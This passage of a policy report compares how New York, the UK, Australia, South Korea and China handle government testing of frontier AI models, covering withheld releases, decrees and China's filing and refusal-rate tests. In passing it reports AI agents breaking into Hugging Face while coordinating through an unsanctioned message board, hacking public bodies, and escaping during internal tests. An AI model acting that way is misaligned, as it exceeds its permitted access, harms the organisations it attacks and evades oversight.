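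The state has made more progress on staffing and registration. In September, Hochul named the first full-time employee of the office, now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). She chose Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

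Several matters are still open:

- The Act divides DIGIT's costs among large developers "in pro rata shares" without stating whether revenue, computing power or something else determines the shares.
- DIGIT may accept reports under a federal standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least roughly as strict, but it has to designate that standard by regulation first.
- The Act does not settle whether DIGIT will ask to see unredacted frameworks, or what a developer must add after its first report of an incident.

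Outsiders will learn little from the incident reports. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. DIGIT's first yearly summary is due in January 2028 and must be anonymised. DIGIT may share the reports with other authorities, and Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) suggests sending them to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use.

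New York is also building a testing centre at Binghamton University, with $30 million from the Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda and other donors. The centre will conduct "independent" tests of frontier systems, according to *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026), and the Taiwanese report adds that it will help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. The RAISE Act does not require developers to give the centre access, so it will have to test models as a customer would or negotiate for further access.

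## The United Kingdom and Australia: proposals for binding duties and the role of voluntary testing

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models by agreement with their developers since 2023. British ministers said in early 2024 that voluntary arrangements might not be enough. A new government promised a law that summer, but by December 2026 no frontier AI bill had appeared. Australia published ten proposed duties in September 2024, then abandoned them fifteen months later in favour of existing law and its own testing institute.

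### The 2023 white paper

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper, a formal statement of policy, on regulating AI. Existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection, would apply five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to contest a decision. The principles would have no legal force at first. The paper proposed no AI law and no new regulator, and it would not have given any public authority the power to test a model.

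The UK government received more than 400 written replies over twelve weeks. Its official response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), reports that many respondents liked the principles but doubted that regulators had the skills and staff to apply them. Respondents had mixed views on whether computing power was a useful measure for governing the largest models.

The UK government held its position on most points, and Sanchez-Graells, in *High hopes but little movement for public sector AI use regulation*, found "very little movement" from the original proposals. The change that most clearly matched a complaint was funding. According to the UK government's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, ministers set aside £10 million to train and equip regulators, part of a package of more than £100 million that also covered research.

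The response also set out "initial thinking" on binding requirements for the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose systems, and raised the possibility that voluntary measures would be "incommensurate to the risk", as Computer Weekly reported. The government said it would legislate only if existing powers could not deal with the risks and it lacked confidence that every relevant company would carry out voluntary measures properly. The law firm Cooley told clients in *UK government sets out approach to AI regulation* to expect an update by the end of 2024.

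The British position became stricter after a consultation, at least on paper, which is unusual among the cases compared here. But the responses may not have caused the change. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before the white paper, and by the time ministers replied to the consultation, they had hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and founded the institute. Either the model's release or the government's own work on AI safety would have been reason enough to reconsider its position on frontier models.

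### A promised bill and its delays

The July 2024 election removed the Conservatives from office before their update was due. Labour had campaigned on binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the aim in its first legislative programme but listed no AI bill. In November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a law would come within a year. The law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into a body independent of ministers.

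That is the closest Britain has come to describing a power to evaluate frontier models in general. It is hard to say how far the power would have reached, because the agreements were never meant to be law. A promise of "early access" works between partners who want to keep working together, but a statutory duty would need a deadline, a list of what the tester may see, and a penalty.

*The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in line with the new Trump administration. The same month, Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. By June, ministers were discussing a broader bill that would also settle the copyright dispute between AI companies and the creative industries, which delayed any law by at least another year.

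Andy Burnham has since become prime minister, and his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attends cabinet. At Labour's 2026 conference, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence (AI that far surpasses human abilities), because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

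John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that this overstated English law. Someone who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil suit from the owners, which is much weaker than a prohibition. Even if Narayan were right about the law, it would have little to do with the case for testing. The frontier models that British hospitals, banks and ministries use come from abroad, and a rule against training models in Britain does not show whether an imported one is safe.

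### What the institute can do without a legal power

An institute without legal powers can still test any model on sale by paying for access, and any open-weight model in full. Any other testing depends on what access the developer offers.

Companies have sometimes given government testers generous access voluntarily. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published their findings. In September 2025 both companies said they had let government testers examine safeguards that were still in development and try versions of their systems with some protections switched off. Few regulators could have demanded that at the time, and the EU's compulsory access did not begin until August 2026.

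A developer has its own reasons to cooperate. The institute's staff find weaknesses that the developer wants to fix before release, and the developer can say that a government has tested its model. These reasons are weakest when a test is likely to go badly or a rival is about to launch.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee described the limits of voluntary cooperation in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. It found that cooperation of this kind does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and the company disagree about a model's safety. The lack of guaranteed action gets less attention than access but may matter more. If the institute concluded that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen and the developer disagreed, the developer could release it the next day. A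 right of access alone would not change that. The committee therefore listed the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment as a separate gap, along with the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims and of evidence of safety before release.

### Models withheld in September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Ruberry (2026) also reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the company had declined to submit the model. About two weeks later, there were reports that OpenAI and Anthropic would both withhold new models, the second such case for Anthropic within a month (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI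 and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

The interruption was short. On 12 October Narayan said that the institute would keep its pre-release access, after what *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) called a White House hold. The same day, the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that scientists were now evaluating the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". By 3 December, Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore had told Parliament that the institute continued to test the world's most capable models before deployment (Reed and Elmore, 2026, *USA*, written question and answer).

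His answer is true of the arrangement as a whole, but he did not indicate that it had failed for at least one major release. Observers usually describe the weakness of voluntary testing as a company's freedom to refuse. Here the American government also seems to have had a say in what a British agency could test, even where the company might have been willing.

A statutory right of access would not have removed that problem. If British law had required Anthropic to hand over the model while the White House told it to wait, the company would have had to disobey one government, and its headquarters, staff and computers are mostly in the United States. Britain could have fined the company or banned the model from the British market, but a ban would also have denied it to British users, including those who wanted to use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. A legal right would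 help most when a developer was simply unwilling to give access, and it would at least put a refusal on record.

METR examined internal data at Anthropic to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's research, and published its report with parts removed. Parliament's business committee asked for the full version. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, saying the missing passages were commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify.

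The committee's chair replied the same day. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted the reason for not publishing the material but said it did not rule out confidential disclosure to the committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. His argument is the stronger one. Worry about competitors is a reason to bind the reader to secrecy, as the EU does for anyone who applies the AI Act, but it doesn't explain why nobody in Parliament may read the report. Anthropic might fairly doubt, though, that a committee of politicians can keep a secret as well as a testing agency can.

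### A late clause in the cyber security bill

The government eventually turned to a different bill from the one it had promised. In October 2026, ministers added provisions on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament and updates the duties of essential services such as utilities and hospitals.

Pressure had been building for months. In February the Conservative MP Ben Spencer proposed an amendment requiring companies to state in incident reports whether a new kind of failure in a machine-learning system was involved, even where someone had prevented the harm (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). The break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board, followed in July. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient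 (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On the same day, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. Members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, described as a kill switch in Kelly's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (2026).

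Ministers were considering new powers several days before the press reported that Anthropic had bypassed the institute, so the withheld models did not prompt them to do so. The Hugging Face incident is the more likely cause, although the loss of access must have strengthened the case for new powers.

On 12 October the Cabinet Office said it would look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, which is close to what Spencer had sought eight months earlier. The amendment followed on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it is meant to help the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and to stop them from recurring.

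Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical opinion piece, read the clause much more widely. On her reading, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their own models, and penalise those that refuse. These powers could apply to a developer if an energy company or data centre used its model, because that would make the developer a critical supplier.

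If Smith is right, Britain's evaluation power would, unusually, depend on where a model is used, whereas the EU and California start from the computation used in training. A modest model in a power station could be covered, while a far more capable one that no essential service had adopted might not be. The power would also fit poorly with testing before release, since a model has no critical customers until someone can buy it. The institute's most valuable access would probably remain voluntary.

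How much of this becomes usable depends on secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an act, and the government has said it will consult industry on those. British governments usually consult before they draft, but this one wrote the enabling clause first, at the last stage where substantial amendments were likely, and left the comments for later. Smith complained that Parliament would have a single day to examine the clause. Consulting later helps the companies because the parts they care about most, such as what an inspector may open and how long they have to comply, are still to be written.

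She also argued that regulation was already reducing Britain's access to new models, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Those figures are a weak argument against an evaluation power in particular, because Britain had no such power when companies held back that 7%. Other laws or ordinary commercial decisions must explain it. The gap of four percentage points between Britain and the EU is a rough upper estimate of the share of releases held back by the EU's extra rules, and only some of those rules concern testing.

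Despite the clause, the business committee's November report still listed the lack of statutory powers of access among ten gaps in British policy. Its recommendations included a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. Burnham's government has put more emphasis on an international agreement, which it hopes to advance during its G20 presidency in 2027.

### Australia's ten guardrails

Australia's industry department published its proposals on 5 September 2024, under the Labor minister Ed Husic, and gave people four weeks to comment. The ten guardrails would have required organisations to:

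1. set up and publish a process for accountability;
2. manage risks;
3. protect systems and control the quality and origin of data;
4. test models and systems before release and monitor them afterwards;
5. keep meaningful human control;
6. tell users when they are dealing with AI or its output;
7. let affected people challenge decisions;
8. share information with others in the supply chain;
9. keep records that allow outsiders to check compliance;
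10. undergo a conformity assessment, which certifies that they have followed the other nine.

The duties would have applied to AI in high-risk settings, such as recruitment or medical devices, and to general-purpose models. The department proposed to cover every general-purpose model, reasoning that nobody can foresee all of a model's uses. It also asked whether a narrower criterion would be better, and mentioned thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

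The fourth guardrail left testing to the organisation. Whether the package would have amounted to an evaluation power depended on the tenth, because the paper allowed the assessor to be the developer, a third party, or a government body or regulator. If a company about to launch a chatbot model in Sydney could assess itself, for example, it would write up its own tests and sign a certificate. A hired assessor would check the records kept under the ninth guardrail and might never run the model. A public authority would have had to satisfy itself about the model before launch only if the law named a regulator as assessor. The law would then have needed an access provision, and the paper contained no draft of one.

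The department also left open how the duties would be enforced. It offered three options: adapting existing laws one sector at a time, passing a framework act that would amend them together, or passing a single AI act with its own regulator. Fines and inspection powers would have fit most naturally in the single AI act.

On the same day, the department issued a voluntary standard with nearly the same list. The main difference was the tenth item, which called for consultation with affected people instead of conformity assessment. The government was willing to recommend that companies test their models straight away, but it needed a law to make them prove to someone else that they had done so.

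Business groups generally wanted the government to adapt existing law before writing a new act, follow international standards, and avoid treating every general-purpose model as high-risk. Safety researchers wanted the reverse, and before the May 2025 election the campaign Australians for AI Safety published an open letter calling for an AI act and a national safety institute. The researchers had a reasonable point about general-purpose models, since a law organised around settings such as hiring has no obvious place for a model that could help with a cyber-attack. But companies were also right that many general-purpose models are small and pose no such danger.

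### The Productivity Commission and the National AI Plan

Labor won the election, but Husic lost his cabinet post and Tim Ayres took over the industry portfolio. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic policy, published an interim report on data and digital technology. It estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over ten years. It recommended pausing the mandatory guardrails until reviews had identified gaps in existing law, and introducing new AI-specific rules only as a last resort.

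This argument is economically sound up to a point. Consumer, privacy and discrimination law already cover many harms from AI, and a second set of duties for the same harm adds cost for little gain. The argument is weaker for frontier models. A review of existing law can establish whether someone injured by an AI product may sue, but it was clear without a review that no Australian law required developers to show a government what an unreleased model could do.

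Under the National AI Plan of 2 December 2025, the government would rely on existing laws and regulators, with changes where they proved inadequate. The plan did not include the ten guardrails as a programme for legislation, so this report classifies them as dropped rather than paused. A week earlier, ministers had announced an AI Safety Institute with A$29.9 million, due to open in early 2026, to test new models and advise regulators. Campaigners therefore got the institute they wanted but not the act. Like its British counterpart, the institute would have to ask developers for access.

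The decision became somewhat harder to defend the following year. Breese mentions reports that AI agents from American laboratories attacked government bodies in several countries, and that an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian public health body. Mandatory testing might not have prevented the hack, but the tenth guardrail would at least have given officials a certificate to examine and someone to hold responsible for it.

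### What best explains the two outcomes

Industry comments on the white paper do not explain well why Britain shelved its plans to legislate. After the one consultation on record, ministers were more willing to legislate than before, and they shelved their plans a year later without publishing a draft for comment. The change of government in 2024 should have made legislation more likely, since Labour had promised more than the Conservatives.

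Of the possible explanations for the delay, relations with the United States fit the timing best. The bill was on course in November 2024, and reports of delay began within weeks of President Trump's inauguration. The government wanted American investment and access to American models, so it had reason not to single out a few American companies for compulsory testing. Like its predecessor, it also hoped AI would revive a slow economy. Donelan (2024), then the Conservative technology secretary, had introduced the consultation response with a forecast that the British AI market would exceed $1 trillion by 2035. The two motives are hard to separate, and the copyright dispute also delayed the bill.

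Private lobbying may also have mattered. In her September letter, Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funder. She called this a clear conflict of interest. The appointment came too late to explain why ministers first delayed the bill, but it illustrates how easily people move between the government and the companies it might regulate.

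Economic policy is the stronger explanation in Australia. The same party stayed in power, and the Productivity Commission, the government's own adviser, recommended a pause four months before the plan. Companies had made similar arguments in the 2024 consultation and also made submissions to the Commission's inquiry, so some of their influence may have reached ministers as the Commission's independent advice. The change of minister probably contributed too. Husic kept calling for an AI act from the back benches, which suggests he would have fought harder for one in cabinet.

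American pressure is a less convincing explanation for Australia. In late August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. Australian ministers presumably noticed, but the Commission had already advised them to stop.

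## South Korea: a law whose reach was set by decree

South Korea passed a general AI law, the AI Basic Act, in December 2024, while Britain and Australia were still deciding whether to write one. The act took effect on 22 January 2026. It lets the science minister investigate companies that offer very powerful AI systems, but the National Assembly left the government to define those systems by decree. The government set such demanding conditions that, when the law took effect, it believed no model in the world met them.

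### What the Act lets officials do

The Act regulates "high-impact" AI according to its use. The listed uses include medical devices, hiring, loans, nuclear facilities and the assessment of schoolchildren, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Article 32 separately covers systems trained with a great deal of computation, whatever their use. The Act does not specify how much computation, but refers to "the standard prescribed by Presidential Decree", in the translation quoted in comments by CCIA (2025), an American technology association.

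A company that offers such a system must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout the system's life, and set up a process for managing them. It must send the results to the minister, according to *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a summary by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim.

Under Article 40, the minister can open a "fact-finding investigation" after receiving a complaint or learning of an actual or suspected violation, according to Shin & Kim. Officials can demand documents and inspect relevant material at a company's offices. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* notes that the minister can then order the company to correct the violation or suspend what it is doing. Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that a company that ignores a corrective order faces a fine of at most 30 million won (about $20,300); California's maximum fine is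 almost 50 times higher.

These powers are closer to the information requests in Article 91 of the EU's AI Act than to the tests in Article 92. The minister might argue that "relevant material" includes the model itself, but a company would surely contest that. South Korea's Act also gives the country's AI Safety Institute a legal basis, but the minister holds the power to investigate.

### From a compute threshold to three conditions

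The Ministry of Science and ICT presented its first draft of the decree on 8 September 2025 and described it as "minimum necessary regulation", according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. It added draft notices and guidelines nine days later and collected opinions on the whole package. A formal draft followed on 12 November, with comments due by 22 December.

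The September and November drafts both set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The Ministry of Science and ICT's press release *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites regulatory trends abroad and advances in AI technology as the reasons for the figure. It lists the EU's 10^25 and California's 10^26 beside the Korean number, so officials knew of both and chose the higher. The foreign precedent for 10^26 was weaker than it looked, because President Trump had revoked the federal order that used it, and Governor Newsom signed California's law three weeks after the first Korean draft.

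The English version of the release and the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* both give the threshold in operations "per second". This is an error, since Article 32 concerns the total number of operations used in training.

Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice on safety as combining compute with risk-based criteria. Under the notice, a system that met the compute condition fell under Article 32 only if it also used the most advanced AI technology of its time and posed a risk of broad and serious effects on human life, physical safety or basic rights.

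Article 24 of the final decree contains all three conditions, according to Shin & Kim. CCIA had asked for this in October, as a fallback if the ministry insisted on a compute threshold. The match is close, but the November draft already allowed for risk factors on top of the threshold, so the ministry may have been moving that way anyway. Setting the conditions in the decree rather than a notice gives companies more certainty and makes it harder for a later minister to widen the power, because a minister can rewrite a notice, whereas the president has to sign a decree. *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) reports that President Lee Jae-myung's government issued this one as Decree No. 36053 on 21 January 2026, a day before it took effect.

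| Part | Drafts, September to November 2025 | In force, January 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | Survived |
| Two further conditions | In a ministerial notice | In the decree | Survived, in a more binding text |
| Safety duties | Assess and reduce risks, and report the results | The same | Survived |
| Grace period | At least a year without fines | At least a year without fines and, with rare exceptions, without investigations | Softened |
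| Event that obliges a foreign company of any size to name a Korean representative | A request for data after an incident | A fine for ignoring a corrective order | Softened |

The last row matters for investigations because, without a local representative, the ministry would have to pursue a company that has no address in South Korea. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative, for example if they have more than a million Korean users a day. A smaller company can now wait to do so until it has ignored an order and paid a fine.

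### What companies and campaigners asked for

CCIA wrote that the safety duties were "not onerous" and matched what companies already did voluntarily. It repeated the objection that compute is a poor measure of risk, citing the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 as a capable model that a compute threshold would miss. It wanted the ministry to judge systems by their capabilities instead. If the ministry kept the threshold, CCIA wanted it to apply only to base models and to be reviewed periodically.

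It also warned that a rule that covered American developers but not Korean and Chinese ones could breach South Korea's trade commitments, including its free trade agreement with the United States. This argument is weaker, because the threshold applies to companies of any nationality and a capability test would probably cover the same American models along with some Chinese ones. Still, the ministry had reason to worry about a trade dispute, and a threshold of 10^25 would have covered more American models.

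The software association BSA made much the same case against compute thresholds in its December comments, *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」 시행령(안)* (2025). It asked for a procedure for developers to submit test results showing that their models were not dangerous. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) criticised "blunt regulatory triggers". Its Korean edition, *통합적 접근의 명암* (김 and 오마르, 2025), argued that compute thresholds add paperwork without making companies more accountable.

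*S. Korea* (Lee, 2025) reported that Korean companies told reporters regulation would hurt their competitiveness, while civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent". *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* (Min) also criticised the regulation as weak and pointed out that the threshold was ten times the EU's. Korean developers had little at stake in Article 32 because officials saw no domestic model that met its conditions. The duties on high-impact AI and on labelling AI output affected many more Korean developers.

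On 24 December, two days after the comment period closed, the ministry said it would finalise the decree with minor amendments and try to reflect other comments in its notices and guidelines, according to MLex's *South Korea says AI Act enforcement decree to be finalized soon* (2025). Safety duties were among the five subjects that drew the most comments. Two days left little time to reconsider the decree, so comments that arrived near the deadline probably affected the text less than the opinions the ministry had collected since September.

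The American associations failed to remove the compute threshold, but they had less reason to object once the government concluded that no model was subject to it.

### How many models met the conditions

In January 2026, officials called the safety duties a world first. They also said the government believed no existing model in South Korea or abroad met the conditions, Jie reported.

Based on published figures, it would be surprising if no developer exceeded the compute threshold. Developers rarely disclose how much compute they use, but EU drafters assumed that 5 to 15 companies were above 10^25, which implies that at most about 15 were above Korea's higher threshold. The US Commerce Department also estimated a maximum of 15 for its own rule. CCIA complained that the Korean threshold would mainly catch American developers, so it presumably expected the threshold to catch at least some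 companies.

Most likely, a few American models had passed 10^26 by January 2026, but the government thought they failed one of the other conditions. In Jie's account, officials did not say which one.

Nobody appears to have published a count for late 2026. If five to ten leading developers each have one or two models above 10^26, there are between 5 and 20 such models. Whether any of them meets all three conditions depends mostly on how the ministry judges the risk. After AI agents hacked several organisations in the summer of 2026, it would be hard to argue that none of these models could do broad and serious harm.

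### A power that applies to nobody

Suppose four invented models are on sale in South Korea.

| Model | Training operations | Most advanced technology | Broad and serious risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 9 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 2 × 10^26 | No, newer methods have overtaken it | Yes |
| D | 3 × 10^26 | Yes | No, according to its developer |

With a threshold of 10^25 and no other condition, Article 32 would cover all four. Raising the threshold to 10^26 leaves C and D, and adding the other two conditions leaves none. The wording of Articles 32 and 40 is the same in each case. Someone reading only the Act would see that the minister can investigate, give orders and ask for fines, but could not tell that these powers apply to nobody when all three conditions are in force.

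If criminals then used Model B to break into a hospital's network, the minister might ask for the model's risk assessment. The developer could reply that Article 32 did not require one, so there was no violation to investigate. The minister could use Article 40 only if the developer might have broken another duty, such as one that applies to high-impact AI.

Model D's case is less clear. Officials need only suspect a violation to open an investigation, so they could dispute the developer's view of the risk. But the third condition is partly circular, because the developer does not have to carry out the Article 32 assessment unless the risk is already serious. Officials would therefore have to dispute the developer's view without that assessment.

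The number of models covered can also change without any amendment. As developers train larger models, more will pass the 10^26 threshold, while more efficient training lets other developers match their abilities below it. Models also lose coverage as they age, because they no longer meet the condition on advanced technology. Millions of people might still be using Model C when its developer's duties under Article 32 end.

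### The grace period

In its first draft in September, the ministry already planned a guidance period before fines. CCIA asked in October for a moratorium on enforcement of at least six months and preferably a year. In the November draft, the ministry promised at least a year without fines, which matches CCIA's preference. Because the period was already planned, CCIA could have influenced only its length.

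BSA thought this was not enough and wanted the ministry to suspend the duties themselves. It argued that a company safe from fines would still have to obey the law, and that officials could still demand its documents, inspect its offices and issue corrective orders. Those steps cost money, expose sensitive information and can damage a company's reputation. The argument is sound for a large developer, since an inspection would be a much greater burden than a fine of $20,300.

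BSA also wanted limits that would outlast the grace period. It proposed requiring officials to have reasonable grounds to believe a violation had occurred, and to get a court's permission before entering a company's premises. The November draft allowed the ministry to skip an investigation if it already had enough evidence or if someone had complained for an improper purpose, but BSA found the second exception too vague. BSA's proposals were ambitious for a decree, because the Act lets the minister act on a suspicion. The National Assembly would probably have had to amend the Act to require a court's permission.

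The ministry refused to suspend the duties but promised flexible enforcement (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). By late January it had extended the grace period to investigations and corrective orders. Jie reported that there would be no investigations, but Shin & Kim, citing the ministry's press releases, wrote that officials would still investigate in very exceptional cases, such as loss of life or human rights violations. Under that exception, officials might not investigate a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

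BSA therefore got most of what it wanted in practice, despite losing on the law. The extension directly addressed its complaint and came within weeks, which is evidence that the complaint had some effect. But BSA's paper quotes an earlier document in which the ministry said the grace period would have practically the same effect as suspending the rules. Officials may have intended to hold back investigations from the start and only said so clearly in January.

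### The first year

The ministry spent the year advising companies, mainly through a help desk. Legislators and officials also amended the rules, but on other matters. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes a May 2026 draft amendment to the decree, which concerned public procurement and groups with poor access to AI, such as jobseekers and farmers. When the related changes to the Act took effect on 21 July, companies were still complaining that the criteria for high-impact AI were unclear, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

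Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was more satisfied. In October it cited South Korea's emphasis on guidance over punishment as an example for other countries, according to *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026). AWS belongs to BSA, which had warned ten months earlier that a grace period alone could seriously hold back innovation.

Critics were more concerned about what would happen after an accident. In November, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reported complaints that the law does not make clear who has which duties and lacks adequate procedures for assigning responsibility and compensating victims when an AI system acting on its own causes harm.

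The promised one-year minimum for the grace period ends on 22 January 2027. Officials have said they may extend the grace period, depending on international standards and market conditions.

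## China: the generative AI measures of 2023 and later rules

Chinese officials check AI models routinely, whereas South Korea's minister had no models powerful enough to investigate, at least when that country's law took effect. Under China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, a company generally can't open a chatbot to the Chinese public until it has assessed the service's security and filed it with the government. The measures apply when a company offers a service to the public, with no compute threshold. Controlling information is one of their main aims.

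The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published a draft of the measures on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. By July it had weakened several duties that companies found hard to meet, but inspectors could still make a provider explain its training data and algorithms.

### From April to July 2023

The table compares the draft, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), with the final text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

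| Part | Draft, April 2023 | Final, July 2023 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | Not expressly excluded | Excluded unless the public is offered the service | Softened, or only clarified |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Every public service, before launch | Services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" | Softened |
| Information for officials | Descriptions of training data, labelling rules, algorithms and technical systems | Explanations of data, labelling rules and algorithms, plus "necessary" technical and data support | Survived, and widened in part |
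| Secrecy duty on inspectors | None | Must protect commercial secrets | Softened |
| Training data | "Ensure" that it is true and accurate | Take "effective measures" to make it more so | Softened |
| Retraining after banned output | Within three months | No fixed deadline, but a new duty to report to the authorities | Softened, with a new duty |
| Fines set by the measures | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None | Dropped |

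It is unclear how much the research exclusion changed. In Huang and colleagues' translation, the draft covered "the research, development, and use" of generative AI products as well as services to the public, so it would have bound a laboratory that never released anything. Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, call this translation misleading and read the draft as covering only people who develop or use such products to serve the public. The Chinese sentence supports them. On that reading, the CAC only made an existing limit explicit. The law firm Han Kun (2023), in *平衡与发展*, still credited the change to public comments and wrote that it eased the worries of businesses using generative AI for internal work.

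The exclusion also lets a developer train its most capable model and use it internally without any assessment under these measures. If an agent escaped during an internal test, as happened at American companies in 2026, the measures would probably not apply.

The draft measures required a security assessment for every public service, but the final version requires one only for services that could influence public opinion. This change helps fewer companies than it seems to, because almost any popular chatbot could meet that description. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, present the assessment as a new burden that offsets lighter penalties, even though the draft already required it.

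Under Article 17 of the draft, officials could ask for information that might influence users' trust or choices. Article 19 of the final text drops that link to users and requires providers to cooperate with inspections. A provider must explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work. (AGORA's English copy has "models" where the Chinese has "scale".) Sun and Zeng think providers must now hand over the data and algorithms themselves. The duty to explain doesn't require that, but the duty to give "data" support might. The article doesn't mention model weights, set a deadline or require inspectors to try an API first, so a provider that wants to refuse deeper access has little text to rely on.

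The accuracy duty was the least realistic part of the draft. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the open internet, so a single false web page could have put a provider in breach of a duty to "ensure" accuracy. A provider can comply with the final version by taking reasonable steps to filter and check its data.

The final text dropped the three-month deadline for retraining but still lists retraining as a way to correct a model. The dropped fine was small (roughly $1,500 to $15,000) and would have applied only where no other law set a penalty. Providers still face fines under other laws, and officials can still suspend a service.

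### How filing and testing work

Formally, a provider assesses its own service and then files it, but in practice filing works much like a licence. The provider sends the CAC's provincial office its assessment report, its test questions and a list of blocked keywords. Officials review these and put their own questions to the model before the service can launch. This questioning is the closest China comes to an evaluation power, although the measures don't describe it.

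By 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the measures took effect, eleven companies had reportedly completed their filings and "received approval", according to Sun and Zeng. App stores help enforce the rules. According to Han Kun, one leading store announced on 31 July 2023 that it was removing nearly 100 apps with ChatGPT-related services, telling developers that they lacked the required licence. The measures were not yet in force, so the store relied on earlier rules about synthetic media.

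For their assessments, providers use TC260-003, a technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. A formal national standard with nearly the same title followed in 2025. The 2024 document requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, such as incitement against the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy. It sets three main tests of a model's answers:

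- From the main bank, testers sample at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- From a bank of questions the model should refuse, they sample at least 300, and it must refuse at least 95%.
- From a bank of questions it should answer, they sample at least 300, and it may refuse no more than 5%.

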